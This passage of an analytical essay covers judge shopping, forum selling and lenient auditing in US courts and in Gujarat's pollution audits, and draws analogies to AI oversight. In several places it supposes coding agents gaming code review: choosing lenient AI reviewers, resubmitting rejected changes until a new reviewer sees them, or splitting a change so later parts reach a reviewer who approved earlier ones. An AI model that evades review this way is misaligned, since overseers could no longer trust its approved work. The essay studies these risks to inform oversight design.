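Nineteen of the suits went to Victoria, Amarillo and Galveston, where one judge heard all new civil cases for at least part of this period. The state's attorney general has an office in Austin, where a plaintiff had an even chance of drawing a judge appointed by a Democratic president. At a hearing in one immigration case, Texas conceded that it had filed in Victoria so that Judge Drew Tipton would hear it. Tipton refused to transfer the case, partly because the federal government had not argued that he was biased.

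Private groups have done the same. The Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine, an anti-abortion organisation based in Tennessee, incorporated in Amarillo soon after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. It then sued there to challenge the approval of mifepristone, a drug used in abortions. Amarillo's only judge, Matthew Kacsmaryk, ruled in its favour in 2023. The Supreme Court put the ruling on hold and later dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue.

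In Louisiana, Judge Terry Doughty hears the great majority of civil cases in the Monroe Division. He blocked the federal Covid-19 vaccine mandate for health workers, according to Ganglmair and colleagues. In July 2023, he ordered federal officials to stop reporting misinformation to social media companies. He also ruled for Louisiana against a pause in oil and gas leasing, according to the Louisiana Attorney General's Office. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Louisiana v. U S Environmental Protection Agency* shows that Judge James Cain received the state's May 2023 suit against the agency. Cain later lifted a pause on gas export permits in a case that Louisiana's attorney general and 15 other states brought in March 2024. These selected cases suggest a pattern, but a full count of where Louisiana filed, like Vladeck's for Texas, would be better evidence.

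Litigants have used single-judge divisions for liberal causes too. In *Single-Minded Criticism of Single Judge Divisions*, McConnell, then the Senate Republican leader, points to William Wayne Justice, who became a federal judge in Tyler, Texas, in 1968. He received every case filed in four of the Eastern District's six divisions. The federal government repeatedly sued Texas there to desegregate its schools and reform its prisons. McConnell argues that people objected to the practice only once they disliked the rulings.

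The record from recent years is more lopsided. During Trump's first term, Democratic attorneys general usually sued in their home courthouses, such as Honolulu and Oakland, and did not regularly seek single-judge divisions, according to Vladeck. The Brennan Center attributes the difference partly to opportunity, since most single-judge divisions have conservative judges, though CBS News notes that Springfield and Worcester, in Massachusetts, each have one judge, appointed by Obama and Biden respectively. In February 2025, a few weeks after a birthright citizenship case arrived in the state, the Massachusetts court began randomly assigning suits that seek to block federal laws nationwide. McConnell argues that a plaintiff doesn't need a single-judge division in a district like Northern California, where Democratic presidents nominated every judge. But judges nominated by the same party can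 disagree, so a random draw there is less predictable than filing in Amarillo.

### Large bankruptcies

A company in Chapter 11 bankruptcy keeps operating while it reorganises its debts, and it can often choose the court. It may file where it has its headquarters, its main place of business or its main assets, or where an affiliate already has a case pending (Antill and Bellon, 2025, *The Real Effects of Bankruptcy Forum Shopping*). The affiliate rule gives large companies the most freedom, because a subsidiary can file first in the preferred district and the rest of the group can then file there too.

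Purdue Pharma, the opioid maker, had its main business in Connecticut but filed for bankruptcy in White Plains, New York. It filed there after a partner company moved its address for receiving legal papers to the surrounding county. Brookings' *The Populist Backlash in Chapter 11* suggests that Purdue chose White Plains because Robert Drain was the only bankruptcy judge there.

Companies have shopped for bankruptcy courts for decades. LoPucki and Whitford's *Venue Choice and Forum Shopping in the Bankruptcy Reorganization of Large Companies* (1991) found extensive forum shopping among the 43 largest public companies to complete a bankruptcy reorganisation between 1979 and 1988. Nearly all had a choice of court. Eisenberg and LoPucki (1999) also found cases concentrating as companies sought out particular judges. LoPucki's *Venue Reform Can Save Companies* (2015) counted 317 large bankruptcies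 over the previous ten years. Companies filed 209 of them in Wilmington, Delaware, or New York City, and 186 of those filings came from companies headquartered elsewhere.

By 2020, companies could often choose the judge as well. Houston's bankruptcy court sent every large case to a panel of two judges, David Jones and Marvin Isgur. Law professor Adam Levitin's blog post *Judge Shopping in Bankruptcy* (Credit Slips, 2021) reports that Jones alone received 39% of large public company bankruptcies in 2020. Jones, Isgur and Drain, three of the country's 375 bankruptcy judges, together received 57%. Levitin's *Judge Shopping in Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2023) puts the top three judges' share at 55%.

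Jones later resigned after admitting to a relationship with a local lawyer. Large filings in his district fell by 65% in early 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas’ Success in Luring Companies Now Extends to Bankruptcies* (2025). The drop is consistent with companies having filed there to get Jones, but the scandal could also have driven them away from the whole court. The slump ended around the time a well-known bankruptcy lawyer took Jones's seat in July 2024. From the start of 2025 to early October, Houston and Dallas together drew 33 large bankruptcies, compared with Delaware's 25.

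### Why a win rate doesn't prove bias

How often plaintiffs win before a popular judge may not show whether the judge favours them, because plaintiffs who seek out a judge may have different cases from those who don't. This difference can push the win rate up or down. In the following invented example, one judge is twice as generous as the other to weak cases.

| | Strong cases won | Weak cases won | Share of cases that are strong | Overall win rate |
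|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable judge | 70% | 40% | 25% | 47.5% |
| Ordinary judge | 70% | 20% | 75% | 57.5% |

Plaintiffs win 10 percentage points less often before the favourable judge because the weak cases go there. If both judges had an even mix of cases, plaintiffs would win 10 points more often before the favourable judge, and if that judge had the strong cases, 30 points more often. Similarly, a company that ranked its AI reviewers by approval rate could mistake a lenient reviewer for a strict one if its agent had chosen which reviewer saw which change.

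This makes it hard to interpret the figures people cite about Albright. The Texas Lawbook quotes a patent lawyer who says that defendants in his court did as well as plaintiffs. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes a mixed record at jury trials, with some very large verdicts, including one of more than $2 billion against Intel. If plaintiffs brought unusually weak patents to Waco, an even record could still reflect a favourable judge. Trial records also leave out most patent cases, because most settle. Helmers and Love found that cases before Albright were 7 to 9 percentage points more likely to settle before any ruling on the merits. Defendants may have paid to avoid an expensive case they expected to win, and a win rate would not count those payments.

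Levitin found that the three most popular judges gave nearly all the approvals of "drive-thru" bankruptcy plans, which move faster than the statutory timelines allow, and concludes that the choice of judge appears to determine the outcome. But companies that wanted a very fast plan had good reason to file with those judges, so some of the difference may reflect which companies came to them. Separating the judges' effect from the companies' choices requires assigning cases without regard to the litigant's preference, such as by random draw.

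### The case for letting plaintiffs choose

Choosing among courts is usually lawful, and Congress allowed some of it on purpose. McConnell notes that since 1962 people have been able to sue federal agencies and officials in the district where they live. The government has lawyers in every district, while an ordinary plaintiff may not be able to afford a case in Washington. According to Brookings, without local divisions some people in the Northern District of Texas would have to drive up to six hours to Dallas.

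Local access is a good reason to have courthouses in small cities, but it doesn't explain why a Tennessee organisation would incorporate in Amarillo. Nor does local access require every local case to go to the local judge. Some districts draw a judge from the whole district and have that judge travel to the local courthouse, although McConnell objects that this would waste judges' time in rural Texas.

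Specialist judges may also be faster and better. The Texas Lawbook interviewed 19 patent lawyers when Waco lost its guaranteed assignments, and 17 defended Albright's handling of patent cases. Two-thirds of the 19 represented companies on both sides of such cases, so this wasn't only the view of plaintiffs' lawyers. *Financial Costs of Judicial Inexperience* (Iverson, Madsen and colleagues, 2023) used the random assignment of bankruptcy judges to show that large cases before new judges took 19% longer.

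Antill and Bellon give the best evidence that forum shopping can help others besides the company doing it. Companies that file for bankruptcy in Delaware may be better run, or in deeper trouble, than similar companies that file elsewhere, so they compared companies by their distance from the Delaware court. Among companies in Maryland, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, being 62 miles closer to the court raised the chance of filing there by 5.1 percentage points. If distance affects a bankruptcy only through the choice of court, comparing near and distant companies in the same state shows the effect of filing in Delaware.

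Filing in Delaware reduced the chance of liquidation by 31 percentage points. Three years after bankruptcy, the average workplace, which had 16 employees before the filing, had lost about 10 fewer than it would have otherwise. Unsecured creditors also became more likely to recover something, which is evidence that the court wasn't simply being lenient toward failing companies. Delaware's advantage largely disappeared when Antill and Bellon compared its cases with cases elsewhere whose judges had similar experience and results, which suggests that the advantage comes from expert judges.

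These results apply to companies whose choice of court depended on distance, which are unlikely to include the very large companies that filed in Houston. The results also support choosing a court more than choosing a judge. LoPucki (2021), in *Who rules big-case bankruptcy?*, reports that Delaware had nine bankruptcy judges, all of whom appeared to be eligible for large cases. Companies could therefore benefit from an expert court without knowing which judge they would get.

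### What choosers respond to

Lawyers and judges often say that companies want predictability. Michael Kaplan, a bankruptcy judge in New Jersey, told Bloomberg Government that lawyers risk their reputations when they recommend a court, so they look for one whose decisions they can predict. LoPucki doubts that this is the whole explanation. Delaware had long handled large bankruptcies, but its share fell from 69% in 2013 to 23% in 2020 as companies moved to newer courts where they could better predict which judge they would get.

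Companies also seem to respond to individual rulings. In 2012, a New York judge transferred the bankruptcy of Patriot Coal, a mining company, to St. Louis. New York's share of large cases peaked at 33% that year and had fallen to about 5% by 2020. LoPucki suggests that the transfer may have caused the decline, though Houston's rise as a place to file probably contributed. No court transferred any of the 193 forum-shopped cases that followed. Companies may have learned to avoid courts that would transfer their cases, or judges may have stopped ordering transfers.

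Repeat players have the most opportunity to learn such differences. One law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, controlled 40% of large bankruptcies in 2020 and early 2021, and took them mainly to Houston, Richmond and White Plains. Texas could similarly use its experience from one policy suit in the next. But smaller litigants can learn them too. In Waco, among firms that had bought patents to enforce them, those with fewer than 50 affiliates accounted for 83% of the increase. They often extended existing campaigns by asserting patents that they or others had already litigated.

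News of Albright's interest in patent cases still took time to spread. Filings in Waco began to rise soon after he arrived in 2018, but they grew fastest in late 2019 and early 2020, after he had publicised that interest. Each patent owner had seen only a few of his decisions, so they had to rely partly on his reputation. A coding agent that submits hundreds of changes to the same three reviewers could learn their habits from their past decisions on its work.

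## Do overseers turn lenient to be chosen?

Letting people choose their overseers can change how the overseers behave. In Waco, Judge Albright told lawyers at meetings that he wanted patent cases and urged patent owners to file in his court. Legal scholars call it "forum selling" when a court or judge changes its practices to attract the parties who choose where to file. If reviewers of AI work responded the same way, oversight could weaken even if the AI never switched reviewers.

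### How choice changes the judge

Klerman and Reilly (2016) point out in *Forum Selling* that some judges want more cases, whether for interest, for prestige or to bring business to their town. The plaintiff usually chooses the court, and picks the one where it expects to win the most at the least cost. A judge who wants more cases therefore has a reason to favour plaintiffs over defendants, who have no say in the choice. If plaintiffs can file almost anywhere, even a few judges who do this can attract a large share of the country's cases.

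The same arithmetic applies to code reviewers. Suppose ten reviewers each pass 10% of faulty changes, and then one raises its rate to 40% to get more work. If a company assigns changes at random, 13% of the faulty ones now pass. If agents choose their reviewers and all pick the lenient one, 40% pass, even though the other nine have kept their standards.

Competition also changes the earlier derivation of drift, which held each AI judge's pass rate constant. In the same notation, letting each pass rate f_i change adds a second term to the growth of the average pass rate m:

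dm/dt = Σ p_i (f_i − m)² + Σ p_i (df_i/dt).

The first term is the drift toward lenient overseers. The second is the change in the overseers' own leniency, weighted by how much work each one gets. The first term falls to zero once all the overseers in use are equally lenient, but the second can still raise average leniency, because strict overseers may copy lenient ones to win back work.

Bankruptcy courts did copy each other. By LoPucki's count, cited by Klerman and Reilly, the Delaware court was handling 87% of large bankruptcies by the end of 1996. Lawyers and judges in other cities then set up committees to find ways to attract cases, and the committees usually recommended Delaware's practices, such as higher fees for lawyers. Of the companies that reorganised in Delaware between 1991 and 1996, 54% failed again within five years, compared with 31% in New York and 14% elsewhere. After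 other courts adopted Delaware's practices, their failure rates rose to about Delaware's level.

The evidence that other courts copied Delaware is stronger than the evidence that this did harm. Law professors Ayotte and Skeel argue that weaker companies chose to file for bankruptcy in Delaware because it was quick and cheap, which would raise the failure rate there whatever the judges did. Antill and Bellon compared near and distant companies and also found benefits from filing there.

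### The Eastern District of Texas

The best-documented case of forum selling is the Eastern District of Texas, which has no major city or large technology industry. Before 2017, a patent owner could sue most companies in almost any district where they sold their products. The Eastern District was outside the top ten for patent suits in 2003 but ranked first in 2007. Its share of patent suits reached 28% in 2014 and 44% in the first half of 2015.

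T. John Ward, the judge who built up the district's patent caseload after his appointment in 1999, said openly that he "sought out patent cases". Klerman and Reilly argue that he and his colleagues attracted them by making one procedure after another more favorable to patent owners. They compare the district's figures with those of other districts.

| Patent cases | Eastern District of Texas | Elsewhere |
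|---|---|---|
| Ended by summary judgment, 2000 to mid-2015 | 0.8% | 3.7% |
| Average number of defendants per case, 2010 | 13 | Under 4 in Delaware and two California districts |
| Requests to transfer the case that succeeded, 1991–2010 | 34.5% | Over 50% in most major patent districts |
| Requests to pause for a Patent Office review that succeeded | About a third | Over half |
| Median time to trial, 2000–2007 | 1.8 years | 2.1 years on average in other busy patent districts |

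Summary judgment is a ruling that ends a case without a trial because the facts leave a jury nothing to decide. It mostly helps defendants in patent cases, where patent owners win more than 60% of trials but only 29% of summary judgments. Several Eastern District judges required parties in patent cases, but not in other cases, to ask permission in a short letter before requesting summary judgment.

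The number of defendants reflects the district's loose rule on joinder, the combining of several parties in one suit. Most courts let a patent owner sue competing companies together only if their products had some real link. In the Eastern District, it was generally enough to allege that the companies had infringed the same patent. This cut the owner's costs, while the defendants had to coordinate with rivals and often share no more trial time than the plaintiff had alone. Congress banned the practice in 2011. On the last day before the ban, patent owners filed 50 suits against 800 defendants. Eastern District judges then began consolidating separate suits until trial, which had much the same effect.

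The district also resisted requests to transfer cases. In one case, it refused partly because the patent owner's lawyers had sent 75,000 pages of electronic documents to their Texas office. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, overturned that decision. It issued ten orders for the district to transfer cases within several years, but the district's transfer rate fell from 9% before the first order to 5% afterwards.

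The transfer figures have other possible explanations. Patent owners may have stopped filing their weakest cases in East Texas, leaving fewer to transfer. The district also transferred 6.8% of its patent cases over the whole period, compared with 4.5% in other districts. Klerman and Reilly reply that most of the district's cases had no connection to East Texas, so it should have transferred far more of them.

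The schedule favoured plaintiffs because they could prepare before filing. Parties had about nine months to exchange evidence, half as long as in Northern California. They also had to hand over all relevant documents without waiting for a request, which burdened the accused company more because it usually holds most of the evidence in a patent case.

Anderson (2015) independently developed a similar theory in *Court Competition for Patent Cases* and explains why the courts competed over procedure. Because one court hears patent appeals from the whole country, trial courts must apply the same patent law, so they attract patent owners with a predictable judge or a faster trial. Appeals courts also give trial judges wide discretion over procedure, and most cases settle before anyone can appeal. In AI oversight, a company might similarly check a reviewer's written criteria and miss a change in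 how much evidence the reviewer asks for.

### What the judges gained

Federal judges have life tenure and their pay doesn't depend on their caseload, so it isn't obvious why they would want more cases. Ward and his colleague Leonard Davis said they enjoyed interesting work. Patent suits also brought money to small towns. A hotel manager in Marshall, Texas, said lawyers in one major patent trial provided 90% of a month's business. Samsung, a frequent defendant, sponsored an ice rink across the street from the courthouse.

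Ward and Davis each had a son who practised patent law in the district. Three of the district's judges left for private practice in less than four years, and their new firms advertised their patent experience. Klerman and Reilly doubt that the judges foresaw these benefits, and they don't claim that anyone consciously bent the rules for gain. The incentives may have affected how the judges saw each question without their noticing.

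Some of the practices, such as the fast schedule and assigning cases by division, also predate the patent boom. But the district's judges adapted the general rules to suit patent owners. Under a 2009 order, Ward received every patent case filed in Texarkana but only 10% of the other civil cases there, so a patent owner who filed in Texarkana was sure to get him. There is strong evidence that the district favoured patent owners. The evidence that it did so to attract them is less direct, and rests largely on the judges' own remarks and on rules like this one.

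### Did the court compete on quality?

Defenders of the Eastern District say that it attracted cases by being fast, predictable and expert. Competition can improve courts. Companies signing a contract often agree in advance which court will hear any dispute. Neither side knows yet who will sue, so both have reason to want a fair and competent court. New York competes for these contracts with expert judges and efficient case management. Klerman and Reilly therefore object to choice by one side alone, but accept that joint choice may be beneficial.

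They test the quality explanation by looking at where potential defendants choose to sue. A company that expects a patent suit can sue first and ask a court to declare that it has done nothing wrong. If the Eastern District offered better justice to everyone, these companies should have sued there too. The district received 15.1% of all patent cases from 2000 to mid-2015 but only 2.5% of these pre-emptive suits.

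Part of the gap could come from the rules on where suits may be filed, which are stricter for these suits than for those brought by patent owners. So Klerman and Reilly looked at 37 pre-emptive suits from 2012 and 2013 against patent owners based in the Eastern District, all of which could have been filed there. Only two were, or about 5%, while patent owners filed 25% of their suits in the district in those years. Some of the companies that filed pre-emptive suits may have wanted to avoid a jury from their opponent's home town. Still, the result is hard to explain if the district was equally attractive to both sides.

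Speed and expertise also don't explain well when the district became popular. Its share of patent suits grew while the median time to trial rose from 1.8 years in 2000–2007 to 2.3 years after that. When it first became popular, it drew cases from California courts that had far more patent experience.

Inviting patent cases was not enough to attract many to the Western District of Pennsylvania. The district adopted special patent rules in 2005, joined a federal programme for patent courts and put a patent link on the front page of its website. Its chief judge said he hoped to attract cases from other states. Apart from a group of related cases that a judicial panel sent there in 2012, filings stayed between 11 and 39 a year. Klerman and Reilly note that the district granted summary judgment slightly more often than average and so gave patent owners no special advantage. But it was also slow,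 so we can't tell whether patent owners stayed away because it didn't favour them or because cases took too long.

Philadelphia's state courts provide a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2009, their president judge said of their centre for mass injury claims, "we're taking business away from other courts." The centre sometimes had juries set damages before deciding whether the defendant was liable, which critics said favoured plaintiffs. In 2012, the court limited both this practice and the combining of cases, and filings soon dropped by 70%.

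Win rates are less helpful. Anderson notes that patent owners won most often in the Northern District of Texas but preferred to file in the Eastern District of Texas and in Delaware. As in Waco, settlements and the mix of cases could explain this.

### Harm to people who can't choose

A court that many litigants choose also hears cases from people who can't go elsewhere. A defendant charged with a crime in Waco usually can't avoid the local judge, and neither can most prisoners who challenge their detention. Researchers use the term "forum crowding" for what happens when so many litigants choose a court that it has less time for these other cases.

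They measured the effects of the extra patent work by how often higher courts reversed the judges' decisions in non-patent cases. A 2017 Supreme Court decision on where patent suits can be filed moved many of them from the Eastern District of Texas to Delaware, which allowed a comparison of the same judges when they were more and less busy. Patent appeals go to a separate court, so the extra patent work didn't also add to the workload of the courts that heard the non-patent appeals.

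Reversals were more common in the crowded periods in both districts, but the Texas comparison rests on only 18 appeals, compared with 158 in Delaware. In Delaware, Judge Leonard Stark's reversal rate more than doubled, and the median time he took to finish a non-patent civil case fell from 460 days to 181. Judge Richard Andrews's reversal rate fell, perhaps because he sent some disputes to mediation and kept more time for the rest. A heavy caseload therefore doesn't always produce worse decisions.

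In Waco, higher courts reversed more than a quarter of Albright's appealed decisions in civil rights and detention cases, but reversed none by two colleagues who heard few patent cases. The comparison covers only 24 appeals, and Albright might have differed from his colleagues anyway. In one criminal case, Antonio Gardner asked to withdraw a guilty plea. Albright refused the next day in a one-word order, "DENIED", then sentenced him to twenty years. The appeals court criticised the lack of reasoning.

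Human reviewers of AI work could become overloaded in the same way. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after fifty or more prompts, so a reviewer who attracts a lot of work might become more lenient just from the volume. Overload is less of a concern with an AI judge, because the company can run as many copies as it pays for.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Courts give only indirect evidence of leniency, because people disagree about which cases plaintiffs should win. Pollution reports are easier to check. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing customers.

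Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different auditing system over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system, while the rest kept choosing and paying their auditors.

The new rules changed several things at once. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

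Under the old system, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit regardless of what the plant emitted. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine airborne matter), but independent measurements found that 59% did. If all the reported violations were real, the auditors passed about 88% of the plants that should have failed.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one. This suggests that the rules changed their behaviour, and that the result wasn't just due to the experiment recruiting more honest people.

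Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the heaviest polluters made most of the reductions. Lenient auditing had therefore affected how much the plants polluted as well as what the auditors reported. An AI developer could likewise have less reason to fix a fault that it expected its auditor to overlook.

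The experiment didn't test random assignment separately from the changes to payment and checking, so these results can't be attributed to random assignment alone. In theory, random assignment stops strict auditors from losing customers but gives careless ones no reason to work harder. Repeat measurements would give them that reason, and central payment would stop the plant from using the fee as leverage. A company that assigned AI reviewers at random but never checked their verdicts would be copying only part of the reform.

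### Who chooses the overseers of AI?

In today's markets for AI judges and safety audits, the company chooses the overseer, not the AI, so any pressure toward leniency comes from what the company wants. A software firm that uses an AI judge to catch bugs in its product suffers when the judge misses them, so it has a reason to pay for strictness. A firm that mainly needs an approval to show a customer or regulator may prefer a lenient overseer. The same company can want both strictness and leniency if one team has to meet a deadline and another has to deal with the failures.

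Disputes over internet domain names show how a private market can favor lenient decision-makers even if none of them changes how they rule. A trademark owner who objects to someone's domain name usually picks and pays the firm that handles the dispute, and the firm picks the arbitrator. Early research that Klerman and Reilly cite found that trademark owners won more often at the two firms that came to dominate the market. A third firm, where they won less often, closed within two years. The dominant firms gave more cases to arbitrators who tended to rule for trademark owners.

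A later, more sophisticated analysis by Kesan and Gallo concluded that efficiency explained the firms' success better than bias did. Klerman and Reilly find this hard to reconcile with the earlier results, and the question remains open.

A company that sells an AI judge could do something similar by switching to a more generous model or lowering the passing score. It might have a good reason, such as wanting to avoid false alarms, as OpenAI did. If a company let its coding agents choose among several vendors and paid for each review, the agents would be in the plaintiffs' position. A vendor that adjusted its AI judge to win more of their work could make it more lenient without intending to.

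Safety audits of AI companies look more like the old system in Gujarat. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually give outsiders access to confidential information under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also influence the timing and scope of an assessment and whether the results are published, so an auditor who wants to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable.

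Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A separate body, modelled on the one that supervises financial auditors in the United States, would check the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. Several authors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know these pressures well but could also gain business from more auditing.

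The proposals on payment and supervision resemble two of the changes in Gujarat. Standard terms would leave less room for bargaining, but a company that still picked its own auditor could choose one with a reputation for leniency.

Companies are already making these choices. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to pick auditors before they know those standards.

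## What have courts done against judge shopping?

Courts and lawmakers have mostly responded to judge shopping with a separate rule for each tactic. A plaintiff can file in a favourable place, resist a transfer, drop a case assigned to an unfavourable judge, or attach a new case to one already before a judge they prefer. A defendant can try to force a judge off the case. American law has a rule against each of these tactics, but every rule has gaps.

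### Filing in a favourable place

Venue rules limit where a plaintiff can sue. Since *TC Heartland* (2017), a patent owner can sue a US company only in the company's state of incorporation or in a district where the company has a regular place of business.

Lower courts then had to decide what counted as a place of business. A judge in the Eastern District of Texas kept a suit against the computer maker Cray because one of its salespeople worked from home there. The Federal Circuit overruled him in *In re Cray* (2017), holding that the place must be physical and belong to the company, not just to an employee. Companies could therefore avoid the district by having no premises in it. In 2019, Apple closed its two shops there and opened one in Dallas, just outside the district. Apple didn't say it moved because of lawsuits, but many patent lawyers assumed it did.

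Plaintiffs can still sue foreign companies in any district. The ruling also didn't stop plaintiffs from choosing their judge within a district, as they did in Waco.

### Keeping the case there

A defendant who wants a case transferred to a more convenient court has to ask the judge the plaintiff chose. In 2023, the Justice Department asked several judges in single-judge divisions, including Kacsmaryk, to send cases to courts with a larger pool of judges. *Democrats unveil another bill taking aim at judge shopping tactics* reports that the department lost every time.

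A defendant who loses a request to move a case can ask an appeals court for a writ of mandamus, an order telling a lower court what to do. Appeals courts grant one only for a clear error. In *In re Volkswagen* (2008), the leading case in Texas, people injured in a Dallas car crash had sued in Marshall, 155 miles away, although the crash and the witnesses had no connection to Marshall. The Fifth Circuit, which hears most federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ordered the case moved to Dallas.

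An appeals court can also stop a judge from transferring a case. In 2024, the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in Fort Worth to block an $8 cap on credit card late fees. Judge Mark Pittman sent the case to Washington and, as the advocacy group Accountable.US recounts, criticised the Chamber for treating courts like a "continental breakfast". The Fifth Circuit blocked the transfer, then blocked Pittman's second attempt.

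### Knowing the judge in advance

If a court assigns cases at random among all the judges in its district, filing in a particular town no longer guarantees a particular judge. In July 2022, the Western District of Texas ordered its clerks to assign Waco's new patent cases at random among twelve judges, including Judge Albright. If each judge was equally likely to be picked, a patent owner's chance of getting Albright fell from near certainty to about 8%.

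Other districts already had similar rules. Shanor notes that the Northern District of New York and the Western District of Missouri draw from all their judges for every division. The Northern District of California does so for some types of cases, including patent cases and securities class actions, and Maine does so when the state is a party. These narrower rules cover the cases where the choice of judge matters most, but not the rest. The Waco order, for example, didn't cover suits against federal policies.

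A random draw also depends on the people who run it. Mead's *Ending Judge-Shopping in Cases Challenging Federal Law* cites the conviction of a court clerk who had steered cases to a particular judge. And a plaintiff can still choose the district whose judges are in the draw.

Congress has closed that last gap for one kind of case. Some challenges to federal regulations go straight to an appeals court. If opponents of the same regulation file in more than one of these courts within ten days, a judicial panel picks one of those courts at random. In 2021, challengers to a federal vaccine rule for large employers filed in all twelve regional appeals courts, and the panel drew the Sixth Circuit. Each court gets one entry however many challenges it receives, so filing repeatedly in the same court doesn't improve its odds. But groups on both sides rush to file in courts they like so that those courts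 are in the draw.

### Dropping a case and trying again

In federal court, a plaintiff can usually drop a case without permission until the defendant files an answer. A plaintiff who is randomly assigned an unwelcome judge can therefore drop the case and refile it to get another random assignment. This is the courtroom version of resubmission. The best-known attempt to punish it comes from Alabama.

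In April 2022, Alabama made it a crime for doctors to give minors puberty blockers or hormones for gender transition. Two teams of lawyers sued, in different districts. One team asked for Judge Myron Thompson, describing its case as related to one about driving licences in which he had ruled for transgender plaintiffs. Both cases went instead to Judge Liles Burke, a Trump appointee. The teams dropped them within minutes of each other on a Friday evening. A few days later, one team filed a new suit with new plaintiffs in the other district, but it also went to Burke. He blocked the ban on these drugs, although an appeals court later reversed him.

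A panel of three judges, one from each Alabama district, investigated the lawyers. The lawyers argued that the rules allowed them to drop a case for any reason. In 2023, the panel concluded that eleven of them had committed misconduct by using that right to manipulate the assignment of judges. In 2025, Burke publicly reprimanded three lawyers and fined one of them.

It took nearly three years and sworn testimony to establish why the lawyers had dropped the cases. The Northern District of Illinois has a simpler rule that doesn't require proof of motive. If a plaintiff drops a case and files another with the same parties and subject, the new one goes to the original judge. The equivalent in code review would be to send a resubmitted change back to the reviewer who rejected it. The Illinois rule wouldn't have caught the Alabama lawyers, however, because they used new plaintiffs and a different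 district. An agent could similarly avoid the original reviewer by rewriting a change enough for it to look new.

### Forcing a judge off the case

Federal judges must withdraw from a case if a close relative is one of the lawyers. A party who dislikes a judge could therefore get a new one by hiring the judge's relative. When BellSouth, a telephone company, faced a discrimination suit before Judge U. W. Clemon in Alabama, it hired Clemon's nephew. The plaintiffs objected, and another judge removed the nephew from the case instead of letting Clemon withdraw. In *In re BellSouth* (2003), the Eleventh Circuit refused to overturn that decision.

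Motive is hard to identify because people also have good reasons to want a particular lawyer. The nephew specialised in employment law, so BellSouth could say it had hired him for his skill. Courts must infer motive from evidence such as when the lawyer joined the case and how often parties before that judge hire the same relative. Mead notes that a lawyer can breach professional duties even by taking a step the rules allow, if its only purpose is to get a more favourable judge.

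### Following an earlier case

Most courts make an exception to random assignment for related cases. If two lawsuits concern the same patent or the same event, giving both to one judge saves work and avoids contradictory rulings. The plaintiff usually claims the connection on a form when filing. If the judge with the earlier case accepts the claim, the court assigns the new case to that judge instead of assigning it at random.

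This lets plaintiffs return to a judge they like. The Alabama lawyers tried to use it to reach Thompson. In New York, Judge Shira Scheindlin suggested at a 2007 hearing that lawyers challenging police searches bring a new suit and mark it as related to the one before her. They did, and in 2013 she ruled that the city's stop-and-frisk practice was unconstitutional. An appeals court then removed her from the case, partly because of that suggestion. It later said that it had found no misconduct, but that her remarks could make her seem partial.

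Related-case rules also weaken random assignment when a plaintiff has many similar suits. Suppose a plaintiff files eight in a district with twelve judges and wants a particular judge. The chance that this judge gets at least one is 1 − (11/12)⁸, or about 50%. If the plaintiff can then move the others to that judge as related cases, it has about an even chance of having that judge hear all eight. Some courts prevent this by moving related cases to whichever judge has the earliest one. An agent that split a large change into eight parts could do the same with its reviewers if later parts went to whoever had approved an earlier one.

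The exception for related cases can be broad or narrow. The American Bar Association (2023) described assignment as random unless a case is related to one that is pending or has already ended. A plaintiff could use this broad version to return to a judge who had ruled in its favor years before. The *BOASBERG Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would limit the exception to cases related to one still pending in the same district and would require the court to publish its reasons.

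### The Judicial Conference's guidance

The Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, tried to set a common standard in March 2024. Its effort grew out of the events in Waco. In November 2021, a Republican and a Democratic senator complained about patent cases in single-judge divisions, and Chief Justice Roberts called for a study. U.S. Courts reports that the committee in charge of it then realised that bankruptcy and other civil cases might have the same problem.

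*Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in the District Courts* (Van Tatenhove, 2024) set out the policy for the country's trial judges. Under it, district courts "should apply district-wide assignment" to suits that seek to block or require enforcement of a state law across the state or a federal law across the country, including regulations and executive orders. The reasoning is that local ties matter less when a ruling will affect people far outside the area.

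The accompanying guidance is broader and encourages courts to avoid assigning any civil case, including patent cases, in a way that makes a particular judge likely. A court could draw judges from the whole district for all cases or certain types, or have the judge in a single-judge division share cases with judges elsewhere. The guidance doesn't cover criminal cases, and the committee was still studying bankruptcy.

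The committee also anticipated that a plaintiff could file a local suit before a chosen judge and ask for a nationwide order later. The guidance therefore suggests that plaintiffs declare such requests on the first page. If a plaintiff adds one within thirty days, or before the case has made significant progress, the judge should send the case back to be randomly reassigned. A plaintiff could still avoid reassignment by waiting until thirty days have passed and the case has made significant progress.

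None of this is binding. The memo stresses that a federal statute lets each court divide its own work and that the policies "should not be viewed as impairing a court's authority or discretion". The judiciary's announcement three days earlier had described district-wide selection as something that would happen, without mentioning that courts could decline. Blackman (2024), in *The Text Of The Policy Approved By The Judicial Conference*, called the announcement badly botched and objected that the policy reached far beyond suits for nationwide injunctions.

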